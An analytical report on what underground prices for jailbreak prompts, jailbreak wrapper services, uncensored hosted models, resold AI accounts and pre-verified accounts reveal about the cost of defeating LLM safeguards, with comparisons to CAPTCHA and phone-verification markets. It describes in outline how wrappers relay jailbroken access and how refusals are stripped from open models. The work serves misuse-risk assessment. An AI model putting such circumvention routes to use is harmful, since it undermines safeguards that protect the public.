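# What black-market prices reveal about the cost of defeating AI safeguards

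## Circumvention cost and the offers that might reveal it

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use safeguards to keep people from using the models for harm. These safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what goes in and what comes out, and controlling who may hold an account. Underground sellers on criminal forums, the messaging service Telegram and the open web offer ways around the safeguards, or models that have none, and many publish their prices.

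Black-market prices interest anyone who has to estimate the risk of misuse, because the estimate depends on how hard the safeguards are to defeat, and measuring that by experiment takes a lot of paid labour. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer would measure it. The developer hires a red team with a financial incentive to break the safeguards and gives them a fixed set of harmful requests. The developer then plots the hours each member spends against the number of requests that member gets answered. The resulting "safeguard evasion cost" curve goes into a model that compares those hours with the time attackers would be willing to spend.

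Their scheme already uses the black market. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it should refuse, and the red team may buy jailbreaks on the dark web with the resources a novice attacker would have. The developer also buys them whenever the asking price drops below what a novice might conceivably spend. An analyst could go further and use the price itself to measure the cost of circumvention. Stuart Schechter proposed something similar for ordinary software in the early 2000s, using the market price of a flaw to measure a system's security. Whether this works for language models depends on what the analyst wants to measure and what the seller is actually selling.

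### Five conditions

Circumvention cost is the money, time, skill and risk of exposure it takes for an attacker to get prohibited help from a model. It depends on the kind of attacker, the model, the kind and amount of help, and the date by which the attacker must get it.

The first thing to specify is the attacker, because the same obstacle takes some people more time and money to overcome than others. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice attacker, someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count an attempt only if that person works at it for more than two weeks. A subscription of a few hundred dollars is small relative to such a budget. A criminal group with its own engineers has other options and may never consider buying one.

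A bypass that works on one model may fail on the next, and models also differ in what they can do once they comply. Nikita Pryamukhin, a malware analyst at the Russian security firm Solar, told the business daily Ведомости that a lack of restrictions does not by itself make a model clever or technically better (*В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов*, 2026). An attacker who bypasses a weak model's safeguards at low cost may gain very little.

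Safeguards also vary in strength by subject. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 55 harmful prompts to 22 models whose refusals had not been removed. The models answered 30% of the malware prompts and 15% of the adult-content prompts without refusing. Lin and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, and the answers averaged less than 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, so many of them would have helped nobody. The gap between subjects is still reason enough not to assume that one kind of help costs as much to obtain as another.

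The quantity offered separates a single lucky answer from weeks of steady assistance. The most extensive offer would be what Clymer and colleagues call a universal jailbreak, a procedure that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as if it had no safeguards. The date of an offer also matters because providers fix vulnerabilities. The hypothetical developer updates its model and filters every 24 hours with the jailbreaks it has found, so an advertisement from August describes, at best, the safeguards in place that month.

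A usable figure would therefore be something like the number of dollars and hours a novice with $30,000 would have needed on 1 October to get 200 answers about malware from one named model, but no advertisement gives a figure in that form.

### Fixed and marginal cost

Circumvention cost also has two parts, which behave very differently in a market: the fixed, one-time cost of finding a working bypass and the marginal cost of each further use.

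Suppose that somebody needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak and values the time at $50 an hour. The fixed cost is $2,000. Suppose further that each answer then costs ten cents in model fees and lost accounts. A person who wants 100 answers and works alone pays $2,010, or about $20 an answer. A seller who finds the same jailbreak and serves 200 customers, each wanting 100 answers, can break even at $20 a customer: $10 towards the search and $10 for use. In general the break-even price is

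p = F/N + c × q

where F is the fixed cost, N the number of paying customers, c the marginal cost of an answer and q the number of answers each customer takes.

If the safeguard were ten times harder to break, so that F was $20,000, and the seller had 2,000 customers, the break-even price would again be $20. Investigators therefore cannot tell the two safeguards apart by price alone. They also need the number of customers, which advertisements seldom state reliably, though investigators sometimes find it by other means. Positive Technologies, a Russian security firm, and ITMO University examined a service using the name WormGPT and found about 200 paid subscriptions among more than 4,000 registered accounts, Ведомости reports. How long the bypass will last is also unknown. In the earlier example, if the provider closes the hole every month, the seller has to recover the $2,000 every month.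 If the hole stays open for a year, the $2,000 comes to only 83 cents a month for each of the 200 customers.

For a customer who receives what the seller promised, $20 is still the money part of the circumvention cost, however hard the bypass was to find. But the price doesn't measure how strong the safeguard is, so a risk estimate may need both the circumvention cost for someone who must find a bypass and the cost for someone who can buy one.

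### How the safeguards stack

Software uses a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. Each request includes a key, a long secret string that identifies the account to charge. The provider charges by the token, a fragment of text that is often a word or part of one, and quotes prices per million tokens. People who use the website or app log in instead, and the service gives their device a credential that keeps them logged in. Security writers also call this credential a token, so "stolen tokens" can mean stolen logins or stolen use of a model.

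*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a provider handles an ordinary request. The provider's servers check the credential, identify the account behind it and compare the account's usage with its limits. The request goes to the model only after these checks, and the provider records the usage against the account. A provider can place a safeguard at each of these steps.

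Clymer and colleagues imagine a set-up that starts with an identity check, known in the industry as know-your-customer (KYC), which makes it hard to open a second account after a ban. An input classifier then screens every request and rejects harmful ones. The model itself is trained to refuse any that get through. If it complies anyway, an output classifier checks the question and answer together and can still block the reply. Both classifiers log what they catch. Repeated incidents lead to a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Real providers use different combinations of these safeguards, and many ask for much less identification.

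The contracts add legal restrictions. Hou and colleagues read the terms of 62 services that offer some free use and found that 48 restricted account sharing and 50 restricted passing access on to others.

Each layer makes the others harder to defeat. A refusal alone wastes one of the attacker's attempts. But if a filter logs attempts and the developer bans accounts that accumulate too many, an attacker searching for a jailbreak loses accounts as well as time, and has to get past another identity check to replace each one. This interaction is hard to measure, so Clymer and colleagues split the test in two. In the main evaluation, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds hours to their score. A separate team determines how many hours to add by trying to get past the identity checks. The market is similarly divided, with some sellers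 supplying jailbreaks and others supplying accounts.

### What is for sale

*Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Rapid7, lists jailbreak wrappers, Telegram bots, prompt packs, stolen accounts, hijacked API keys and deployments of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Rapid7 treats the prices it saw as "indicative, not definitive", because fraud, rebranding and police takedowns keep changing them. For inferring the cost of circumvention, the offers fall into five kinds.

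The simplest offer is the jailbreak prompt, a piece of text that buyers use with their own accounts. The security firm Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026), jailbreaking was the biggest AI topic there, and discussion of it rose by roughly three quarters over the period. Of all the offers, a prompt is the closest to a pure bypass, because its price includes no computing or account. But buyers can easily copy the text and pass it on.

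A wrapper service is a paid chatbot that saves the customer that trouble by adding a jailbreak to each question and forwarding it to someone else's model. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes one such service, Kriminal, as a reseller of jailbroken access to xAI's Grok. Kriminal has a public price page with five tiers. A wrapper's price has to cover the bypass, its repair after every patch, the accounts that the provider bans and the fees for the model. That price includes more of the circumvention cost than a prompt's price does, but mixes it with ordinary business costs.

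Hosted uncensored models look the same to the customer, but the seller runs a model that has lost its refusals or never had any. The security firm Sophos found one such service, Luciferus, on the Exploit forum in August 2026. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports that the forum advertisement listed prices of $35 to $75 a month, while the service's own website listed $22 to $47.14. Sophos sent the cheapest tier one request for malware and got source code back, which the researchers did not run.

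Resold access is use of a commercial model through an account or key that somebody has stolen, opened fraudulently or pooled against the provider's terms. Many sellers use a relay, a proxy that sends customers' requests through a pool of accounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, from the login software company Okta, traces the supply to fake sign-ups and takeovers of real accounts. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports discounts of 70% to 90% off subscription prices, and says access may be sold as an account, a number of tokens or a number of requests. *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a Financial Times report in which Google's threat researchers put the top discount at 97%. Some of those sellers promise a free replacement login if the provider bans the first.

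A stolen login gives the customer the same trained model, with the same refusals and filters, as the rightful owner gets, and many customers want nothing more. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes much of the demand to researchers and students who cannot afford official prices or who live where providers do not sell. A discount can therefore have little to do with safeguards. In one of Bitsight's examples, a reseller offered GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, at $0.053 per million input tokens, about 95% below the official API's $1.12, even though anyone can download GLM and run it with no provider watching.

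The last kind of offer is for an account that has already passed the checks for a restricted model. InfoStealers' *The Pulling of Mythos Offline*, a post on the blog of the security firm Hudson Rock, appeared after US export controls had taken Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. It shows forum threads that offer pre-verified AI accounts, along with services that use deepfakes to fool identity checks. The evidence is thin, because the post relies on screenshots of advertisements, gives no prices in its text and reports no test purchase. Hudson Rock also sells protection against stolen credentials. Still, a reliable price for such accounts could inform a developer's judgement of its identity checks. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team cannot lawfully try every way round such a check and that the developer must rely on expert judgement for the rest.

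| Offer | What the buyer receives | Safeguard it gets past | Cost its price could bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | Text to use with one's own account | Refusals, and filters if the text works on them too | Fixed cost of finding a bypass, shared among an unknown number of buyers |
| Wrapper service | A chatbot that adds a jailbreak and forwards questions to another company's model | Refusals and filters; the seller also absorbs account bans | Fixed cost of the bypass and its repair, plus the marginal cost of accounts and model use |
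| Hosted uncensored model | A chatbot on a model without refusals | None on any commercial model | Hosting, hardware and the seller's margin |
| Resold access | An account, a key, or a quota of tokens or requests | Account controls: region, payment, usage limits, bans | Cost of obtaining and replacing accounts |
| Account cleared for a restricted model | A login that has passed an identity check | Identity checks and limits on who may use the model | Cost of a false or borrowed identity, including the risk of exposure |

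An attacker may need offers from more than one row. Somebody who has no account and wants prohibited help from a commercial model must pay for both access and a jailbreak, either separately or bundled in a wrapper, so neither the access price nor the jailbreak price alone is that person's circumvention cost.

### Models with nothing to circumvent

The third row is the easiest to misread, because its advertisements promise the same freedom as the others in the same language. Its sellers never had to defeat the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or any other commercial model, so their prices carry no information about those safeguards.

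The raw material is plentiful. In the first systematic study of uncensored models, Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 text models from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored". They then trained a classifier on the models' descriptions and on the links between models and the models or datasets behind them, and it marked 11,598 as uncensored. In a test of 84 of these, the models answered 69% of harmful prompts without a refusal, against 23% for the 22 models with refusals. The count overstates the variety, since about three quarters of the 11,598 are compressed copies of other models, but 25 of the 11,598 have more than a million downloads each.

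Such a model is also cheap to make. By their makers' descriptions, only 39 of the models came from the expensive methods that retrain every part of a model. Another 548 came from a technique that removes refusals without retraining, and public scripts automate much of the work.

Lin and colleagues also searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums, following an earlier study of malicious AI services known as the Malla study. They found 32 listings about uncensored models, which together named 61 models. Twenty of the listings (62.5%) promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users taught others to build their own substitutes for paid services such as WormGPT. One user posted a script for a self-hosted chatbot called DarkGPT and explained which free models to use with it. The sample is small, and the search could find only posts that named a model. Still, sellers cannot charge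 much for the absence of refusals when their customers can read free instructions on the same forum.

Such a seller can charge for convenience. Oleg Skulkin, who heads threat intelligence at the Russian firm BI.ZONE, told Vedomosti that the main customers are beginners, and that a ready-made service saves them from having to get past safeguards or run a model on their own hardware. Pryamukhin added that some customers do not know that public models exist and think the "hacker" model is a unique product. Lin and colleagues' figures for ordinary websites fit this account. Among the web applications they studied, 59% of the options that ran on uncensored open models required payment, against 64% of those that ran on open models with refusals intact. If customers were paying mainly for the missing refusals, we would expect a higher share of the uncensored options to require payment. The comparison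 is weak because it covers only whether a site charges, not how much.

Prices in this row are still useful for showing what an attacker pays for whatever help an open model can give. If that help is enough, the attacker has no reason to break a commercial safeguard. Bitsight saw skilled forum members moving towards open-weight models on rented servers, where no provider checks requests or bans accounts.

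Putting an advertisement in the right row takes investigation because sellers misdescribe their goods. The Luciferus advertisement claims a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that the model is a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen. The Record reported in 2025 that new versions of WormGPT were adaptations of existing models. Rapid7 finds that services now sold as WormGPT share no code with the 2023 original and are often wrappers around models such as Grok or Mixtral. The WormGPT that Positive Technologies and ITMO examined ran on Mistral-7B, an open model. Lin and colleagues note that the first version of Mistral-7B had no moderation mechanisms, and it has nearly 20 million downloads, the most in their table. A price quoted for "WormGPT" could therefore reflect either the cost of getting past Grok's refusals or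 the rent on a server.

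## When prices have measured the strength of a defence

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Stuart Schechter (2002) argued that customers would pay for more secure software but couldn't tell which programs were more secure. He proposed measuring a program's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. Cryptographers already estimated what an adversary would spend using the cheapest tools and the best known methods. Schechter reasoned that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is probably strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

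### Bounds from rewards

Schechter's method is to offer money and see who takes it. Suppose a company offers $5,000 for the first working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) against a rival's product, and somebody accepts. A criminal could have bought the same exploit for the same price, so the rival's cost to break is at most $5,000 and probably less. For its own product, the company pays $5,000 for each separate flaw reported and repairs it, until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than $5,000 would profit by reporting it, and would earn more from the company than from a criminal who offered less. Once the reports stop, the company can claim a cost to break of at least $5,000. RSA, a maker of encryption products, had already offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys.

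An underground advertisement can supply only an upper bound on the cost of circumvention. If a jailbreak on sale for $300 works, circumvention costs the buyer at most $300 plus the time and risk of the purchase. But even if that is the cheapest working jailbreak on a forum, some members may be able to find one themselves with $20 worth of their time. To show that nobody can, someone would have to offer money for a jailbreak and have nobody supply one.

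Schechter's buyer also makes the seller sign a confidentiality agreement to keep the exploit from the rival, who would repair the flaw at the buyer's expense. One buyer therefore has to cover the whole fixed cost of finding the flaw, which a jailbreak seller can spread across many buyers.

A fixed reward can overpay, because some testers would have accepted less. Schechter therefore suggests starting low and raising the reward over time. The tester who can find a flaw at the lowest cost can't wait long, because the tester with the next-lowest cost may claim the reward first. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, recognised this as a reverse Dutch auction, in which one buyer raises the price until one of many possible sellers accepts it. In his example, the reward starts at $100 and grows by $1 an hour. (The text gives $1 a day, but the calculations use an hourly increase.) After 14 days without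 a report, the reward has reached $436, and the company puts the product on sale.

Ozment also found several ways the measurement can go wrong. Testers have to learn a product before they can find flaws in it, so a reward may go unclaimed because few people have tried. Testers may agree to wait for a higher reward. A tester can also collect the reward and then sell the same flaw to criminals before the company repairs it, so they may accept a reward smaller than the cost of finding the flaw.

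Testers only need to hurry if others are likely to find the same flaws. Eric Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate over long periods, which would mean that repairs do little to make the next flaw harder to find. Ozment doubts Rescorla's assumption that flaws turn up at random, but accepts that if it holds, a tester who has found a flaw need not worry about a rival finding it too. The price would then depend on the tester's patience as well as on the work involved.

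Böhme (2006), in *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, compared four types of market: bug challenges like Schechter's, brokers who deal in flaws, exploit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on a security event) and cyber-insurance. Their prices measure different things. An insurance premium, for instance, also depends on how much the customer could lose, so it cannot be used as a measure of the cost to break.

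### Solved CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, usually a set of distorted letters, that a website shows visitors to check that they are human. Spammers who wanted thousands of email accounts paid people to solve these puzzles. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied the resulting market as both customers and workers. They sent a puzzle every five minutes to eight solving services, for up to 133 days, using puzzles from 25 popular websites and from the supplier reCaptcha. They also signed up as solvers with two of the sites that recruit them, and recorded about 54,000 puzzles to see which websites the customers were targeting.

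The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles. All but one got more than 86% of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. To check the answers, the researchers treated the most common answer across the services as correct. They then tested this rule by hand on 1,025 puzzles and found an error rate of about 8%.

For a spammer, the price of a solution is the cost of getting past the CAPTCHA. Motoyama and colleagues used an earlier estimate that one spam message brings in about $0.00001. At $1 per thousand puzzles, a new account has to send about 100 messages to cover the cost of its puzzle, and a website that closes accounts sooner than that makes the spam unprofitable. They warn that the revenue estimate comes from a single study of a different way of sending spam.

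The price is a much weaker measure of how hard the puzzles are for a computer. Suppose a program to solve a new type of CAPTCHA costs $10,000 to write and gets 30% of the puzzles right. Workers at the time would solve them for as little as $0.50 per thousand. The program would need 20 million correct answers, or more than 65 million attempts, to become cheaper than the workers, and websites could change the puzzle long before that. CAPTCHAs had largely stopped automated solvers, but a thousand solutions sold for as little as $1 because human labour set the price.

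Solvers' wages fell from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to about $1.50 by mid-2008 and $0.75 in 2010, as employers moved their recruiting from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The cost of hiring someone to get past the defence therefore fell by roughly 90%, but the puzzles need not have become any easier.

One episode comes closer to showing how a price responds to a harder defence. In December 2009 Microsoft added a puzzle called Asirra to its Club Bing site. Visitors had to pick out the cats from pictures of cats and dogs. Five weeks later a service called DeCaptcher began supporting Asirra at $4 per thousand, double its usual price. When the researchers tested the new option, the median answer took 39 seconds, compared with 17 for ordinary puzzles, and 46.5% of the answers were right. The price had risen with the difficulty, but DeCaptcher did not seem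 to have doubled its workers' pay, so part of the increase was probably profit. The operator of one service, speaking anonymously, told the researchers that half of his revenue was profit. If that is typical, prices could be double the sellers' costs even in a competitive market.

Prices also differed between services for what may have been the same labour. BeatCaptchas charged $6 per thousand puzzles and appeared to pass them to DeCaptcher, which charged $2. Schechter's definition uses the lowest cost, so an analyst should look for the lowest price at which a service reliably delivers, rather than an average. That price can also depend on how many solutions a buyer needs per second. At a busy hour, a bid of $2 per thousand bought 8 solutions a second from DeCaptcher, and a bid of $5 bought 18.

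### Phone-verified accounts

As a second defence, websites sent a code to the new user's phone. Google required this only for suspicious sign-ups, such as several from the same internet address. Motoyama and colleagues report what they call anecdotal evidence that Gmail accounts, which had typically cost $8 per thousand on the underground market, then became hard to find at any price.

Sellers later found ways to supply phone-verified accounts. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a set of slides by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, puts their price at 10 to 100 times that of ordinary accounts. The slides list Yahoo accounts at $8 per thousand, so at that base price a phone-verified account would cost between 8 and 80 cents. Human-solved CAPTCHAs cost $0.70 per thousand, or less than a tenth of a cent each. The phone check evidently added far more to the price of an account than the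 CAPTCHA did.

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), the paper behind the slides, reports a ten-month study. The researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and obtained a random sample of 300,000 more through Google. They found that criminals relied heavily on free internet telephone numbers to avoid the expense that phone verification was supposed to impose. The cost to an attacker therefore depends on the cheapest kind of number that the website accepts, and the website can raise that cost by rejecting that kind.

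*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), a daily index of what it costs to pass phone checks, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team identified 17 vendors of text-message verifications, ranked them by web traffic and chose those in the top ten that had open data on prices and stock. The index averages their prices, giving more weight to vendors with more stock. A throwaway number typically costs less than 30 US cents, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

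The differences between countries are much larger. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Here the price does seem to rise with the strength of the defence.

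Prices can also rise when the defence stays the same. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because influence campaigns increased demand. Both apps tie accounts to visible phone numbers, so a campaign needs local ones. The researchers found no link between prices and elections on Facebook, where a campaign can use an account registered in Russia to post about an American election. A campaign that can use Russian accounts doesn't have to pay the high Japanese price.

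In the team's test purchases, fake US Facebook accounts passed verification 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If both charged the US average of 26 cents and gave no refunds, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first vendor and less than 29 cents from the second. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the type of phone number. Vendors can buy virtual numbers cheaply in bulk, but many platforms have learned to block them. A number on a physical SIM card is hard to tell from an ordinary customer's.

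The index covers at least one AI company, OpenAI, which COTSI's methodology lists under cloud infrastructure. Neither the methodology nor the University of Cambridge's announcement quotes an OpenAI price. Such a price would measure the phone check on a new account, which is only one part of a provider's account controls, and would not measure refusals or filters. It might also be a poor guide to what the number cost the vendor. Anton Dek, who co-led the research, says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the cost of the card from apps in high demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, and then profit from all the others. If OpenAI is one of the others, its price could be a few cents even where SIM cards are expensive.

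### Exploits for sale

Schechter had software exploits in mind, but their prices have been the hardest to interpret. A blog post, *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006), discussed the idea of using such a price as a proxy for the strength of a system's security. Its example was an exploit for a flaw in how Windows handled a type of image file, which Russian hackers had reportedly sold for $4,000. But the hackers sold it to anyone who would pay, so the flaw could have cost far more than $4,000 to find.

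Prices are even harder to interpret when brokers are involved. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* describes firms such as iDefense, which pay for each flaw reported to them and share the information with their clients. The amount such a firm can pay presumably depends on how much its clients are worth to it, as well as on the work it took to find the flaw.

Some security specialists doubted that anyone could get usable prices from this market. The post *Economics of Vulnerabilities* (2006) argued that legal threats and uncertainty would distort trade too much, though it said this might be fixable. A reader objected that he could already sell a flaw in a dozen places. Both could be right, since flaws can sell steadily without their prices being made public, and skilled attackers have good reason to deal privately.

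Analysts sometimes use expert estimates instead. Wollenweber (2008), writing on a security mailing list, described figures from the security firm Immunity as estimates of what an adversary might pay skilled hackers to develop an exploit, rather than market prices. He thought the relative sizes of the figures mattered more than the actual numbers, because they show which parts of a system most need protection.

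### What makes a price informative

CAPTCHA solutions and phone verifications are easier to price than exploits because their sellers have little to discover. A worker who types distorted letters has almost no fixed costs. Most of the cost recurs with every sale, so the number of customers hardly affects the price. A vendor of phone verifications has to buy equipment and SIM cards, but these are ordinary expenses that continue as the business grows. Almost all of the cost of an exploit is fixed, so its price depends heavily on the number of buyers.

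Solved CAPTCHAs and verification codes also differ from exploits as goods. Each solution or code works only once, so customers return for more and the seller has to produce a new one for each sale. One correct solution is as good as another, and the customer soon knows whether it worked. A seller can deliver the same exploit to any number of people. Each exploit is different, though, and a buyer who inspects the code before paying may no longer need to buy it.

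An analyst can learn about a defence from a price when the good is standard enough for two sellers' prices to refer to the same thing. There must also be many trades, because a single sale may reflect one buyer's urgency or one seller's guess. Buyers need to be able to test what they get, or the price may only show what people will pay for a fraud. If sellers can copy the good freely, the analyst can't work out the fixed cost from the price without knowing how many customers share it.

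The last condition is that no cheaper substitute caps the price. Human solvers, for example, capped what sellers could charge for CAPTCHA-solving software. A capped price still shows what the attacker pays, but the safeguard could become much stronger without the price changing.

The offers for getting past AI safeguards meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Condition | Jailbreak prompt | Wrapper service | Resold access |
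|---|---|---|---|
| Standard good | No: prompts differ in the models and subjects they work on | Partly: subscriptions look alike, but the model behind them varies | Mostly: the provider defines the model and the token, though sellers use several units |
| Many trades | Unclear: forum discussion is no record of sales | Unclear: sellers publish prices but seldom reliable customer numbers | Probably: many customers want only a discount |
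| Buyer can test it | Poorly before paying, because seeing the text gives it away | Mostly: the answers are visible, the model behind them is not | Mostly: a login works or fails at once, but a relay can hide which model replies |
| Seller cannot copy it freely | No: anyone can copy text | Mostly: each answer uses computing and may cost an account | Mostly: use draws down a quota, though several customers can share a login |
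| No cheaper substitute | No: buyers pass prompts on, and uncensored models are free to download | No, where an open model can give the same help | Partly: the official price is a ceiling for anyone allowed to pay it |

The price of resold access is the best measure of a defence's strength, but it provides little information about refusals. The price of jailbreak prompts is the worst measure by almost every criterion. An analyst who wants to learn about refusals and filters from a price will usually have to start with wrapper services, whose customers buy a continuing supply of answers. The price of a wrapper service is most informative when customers want help that open models can't give.

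A difference between one seller's prices may be easier to interpret than a single price. DeCaptcher sold ordinary puzzles and Asirra puzzles at the same time, so the seller's reputation or location cannot explain why the Asirra puzzles cost twice as much. If a wrapper service raised its price just after a provider strengthened a filter, while services built on other models did not, the increase would be some evidence about the filter. But a seller might instead absorb the extra cost or stop selling. An analyst who tracks prices should therefore also record offers that disappear, as those for Gmail accounts did for a time after Google added its phone check.

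## Collecting prices from a small market full of scams

Collecting prices for malicious AI services takes seven steps: choose the forums and dates, record the asking prices, remove duplicates and rebrands, obtain samples lawfully, test them, look for payment records and report the uncertainty. Lin, Cui and colleagues took most of these steps in 2023 and published enough detail in *Malla* (2024) for others to check the results. The title is short for malicious applications of large language models. Lin, Li and colleagues later followed this study when they searched forums for uncensored models.

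### Forums and dates

Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums between 30 November 2022 and 12 October 2023. They searched with 145 keywords related to "large language model", had GPT-4 filter the results, and checked the rest by hand. This left 25 listings, about one in 530, which advertised 14 services. The manual check would catch listings that GPT-4 had wrongly kept but not those it had wrongly discarded, so 25 is a minimum.

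The number of listings for such services rose from two to 12 during July and August 2023, so a survey that ended in June would have found almost no market.

The choice of sites matters as much, and it goes out of date. None of the nine was on Telegram, where Rapid7 now finds many of the cheapest services. ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, reports in its *Flash Report* (2026) that one forum member mentioned sellers offering low-cost jailbreak prompts through Telegram channels and bots. Okta thinks more offers of resold access are in Chinese than in English. An analyst who repeated the 2023 search on the same nine sites would probably miss much of today's market.

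### Asking prices

For each service, the table lists the asking prices Lin and colleagues recorded, what happened when they tried to get a sample, how often the sample produced code that compiled when prompted for malware, and the service's status as of March 2024.

| Service | Asking price, 2023 | Attempt to get a sample | Responses with code that compiled | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Obtained | 67% | Gone |
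| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Obtained | 65% | Gone |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Obtained | 57% | Gone |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Obtained | 52% | Gone |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Obtained | 29% | Working |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | Obtained | 22% | Gone |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Obtained | 21% | Working |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Obtained | 11% | Working |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | Obtained | 5% | Working |
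| WormGPT | €109 a month | Paid, nothing arrived | – | Seller had announced closure |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Paid, nothing arrived | – | Listing gone |
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Paid, nothing arrived | – | Listing still up |
| DarkBERT | $90 a month | Seller refused | – | Listing still up |
| DarkBARD | $80 a month | No order described | – | Listing still up |

The prices are hard to compare because they come in different units. Eight services charged by the month, two charged by the message, and two charged a flat fee. Two took only the tokens that members of Hack Forums use among themselves. XXXGPT's $90 a month would have bought 900 messages from FreedomGPT or nearly 5,800 from DarkGPT, so the cheapest choice depended on how many messages the customer planned to send. In their text, Lin and colleagues give a range of $5 to $199 a month, but the lowest monthly price in their table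 is $64.98.

The monthly price also depends on the length of the subscription. Sellers of the newer WormGPT, FraudGPT and EvilGPT services that The Record described in 2025 typically charged €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, which is less than €46 a month. Some also offered a private set-up for €5,000.

The dollar value of a price set in cryptocurrency changes even when the seller leaves the price alone. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* mentions a service, DarkestGPT, that started at 0.0015 bitcoin a month. One bitcoin cost $26,353 in CoinMarketCap's *Historical Snapshot* (2023) for 27 September, and CoinMarketCap had it at $29,918 by 21 October. The subscription would have gone from $39.53 to $44.88 in 24 days. The analyst should therefore record the price in its original currency, along with the date, and convert it afterwards.

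Even careful observers can report different prices for the same product. Rapid7 reports that FraudGPT cost a few hundred dollars a month when it appeared in mid-2023, while Lin and colleagues recorded €90. Both could be right if the seller offered several tiers or changed the price. A dated copy of the advertisement would resolve the discrepancy.

### Duplicates and rebrands

Lin and colleagues traced the 25 listings to 11 sellers. One seller had posted 11 of the listings across two marketplaces, so an average price over all 25 would have given that seller nearly half the weight. The paper reports an average of 1.27 listings per seller, but that is the number of services per seller. The average number of listings is 25 divided by 11, or 2.27.

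Two offers with the same name may be unrelated. The DarkGPT of 2023 was a paid service, but Lin, Li and colleagues later found a forum member giving away a script for a chatbot with that name. Lin and colleagues' slides from an August 2024 conference list a newer "Dark-GPT" among services that had appeared since October 2023. Rapid7 names DarkGPT, EscapeGPT, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and BadGPT among the minor brands of 2026, although the original services had all stopped working by March 2024. Rapid7 regards most such names as disposable labels that let a seller start again after a takedown or a failure.

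Conversely, services with different names can be much the same underneath. The nine services that Lin and colleagues obtained ran on only four models. Five used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, three used older OpenAI models, and one used an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2.

An analyst should treat two listings as one offer if they run on the same model and share a seller, website or payment address, even if their names differ. It also helps to report the numbers of listings, services and sellers separately, because "25 listings, 14 services, 11 sellers" gives a much better idea of how little evidence there is than any one of those numbers.

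### Obtaining samples

A researcher who buys a criminal service is paying a criminal and may be breaking the law. Lin and colleagues got approval from their university's institutional review board, which examines research for possible harm to people, and worked with the board's counsel to write rules for purchases. They always asked for a free trial copy first, bought nothing from a seller who provided one, and never tried to find out who a seller was. They also followed legal guidance on sting operations. An analyst outside a university would need similar legal advice and someone with the authority to block a purchase.

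The researchers obtained nine samples; they bought seven and got two for free. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to email access automatically once the payment cleared, but received nothing. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when they asked what it could do, and refused to deal with them. They had no sample of DarkBARD either, but they don't mention ordering it.

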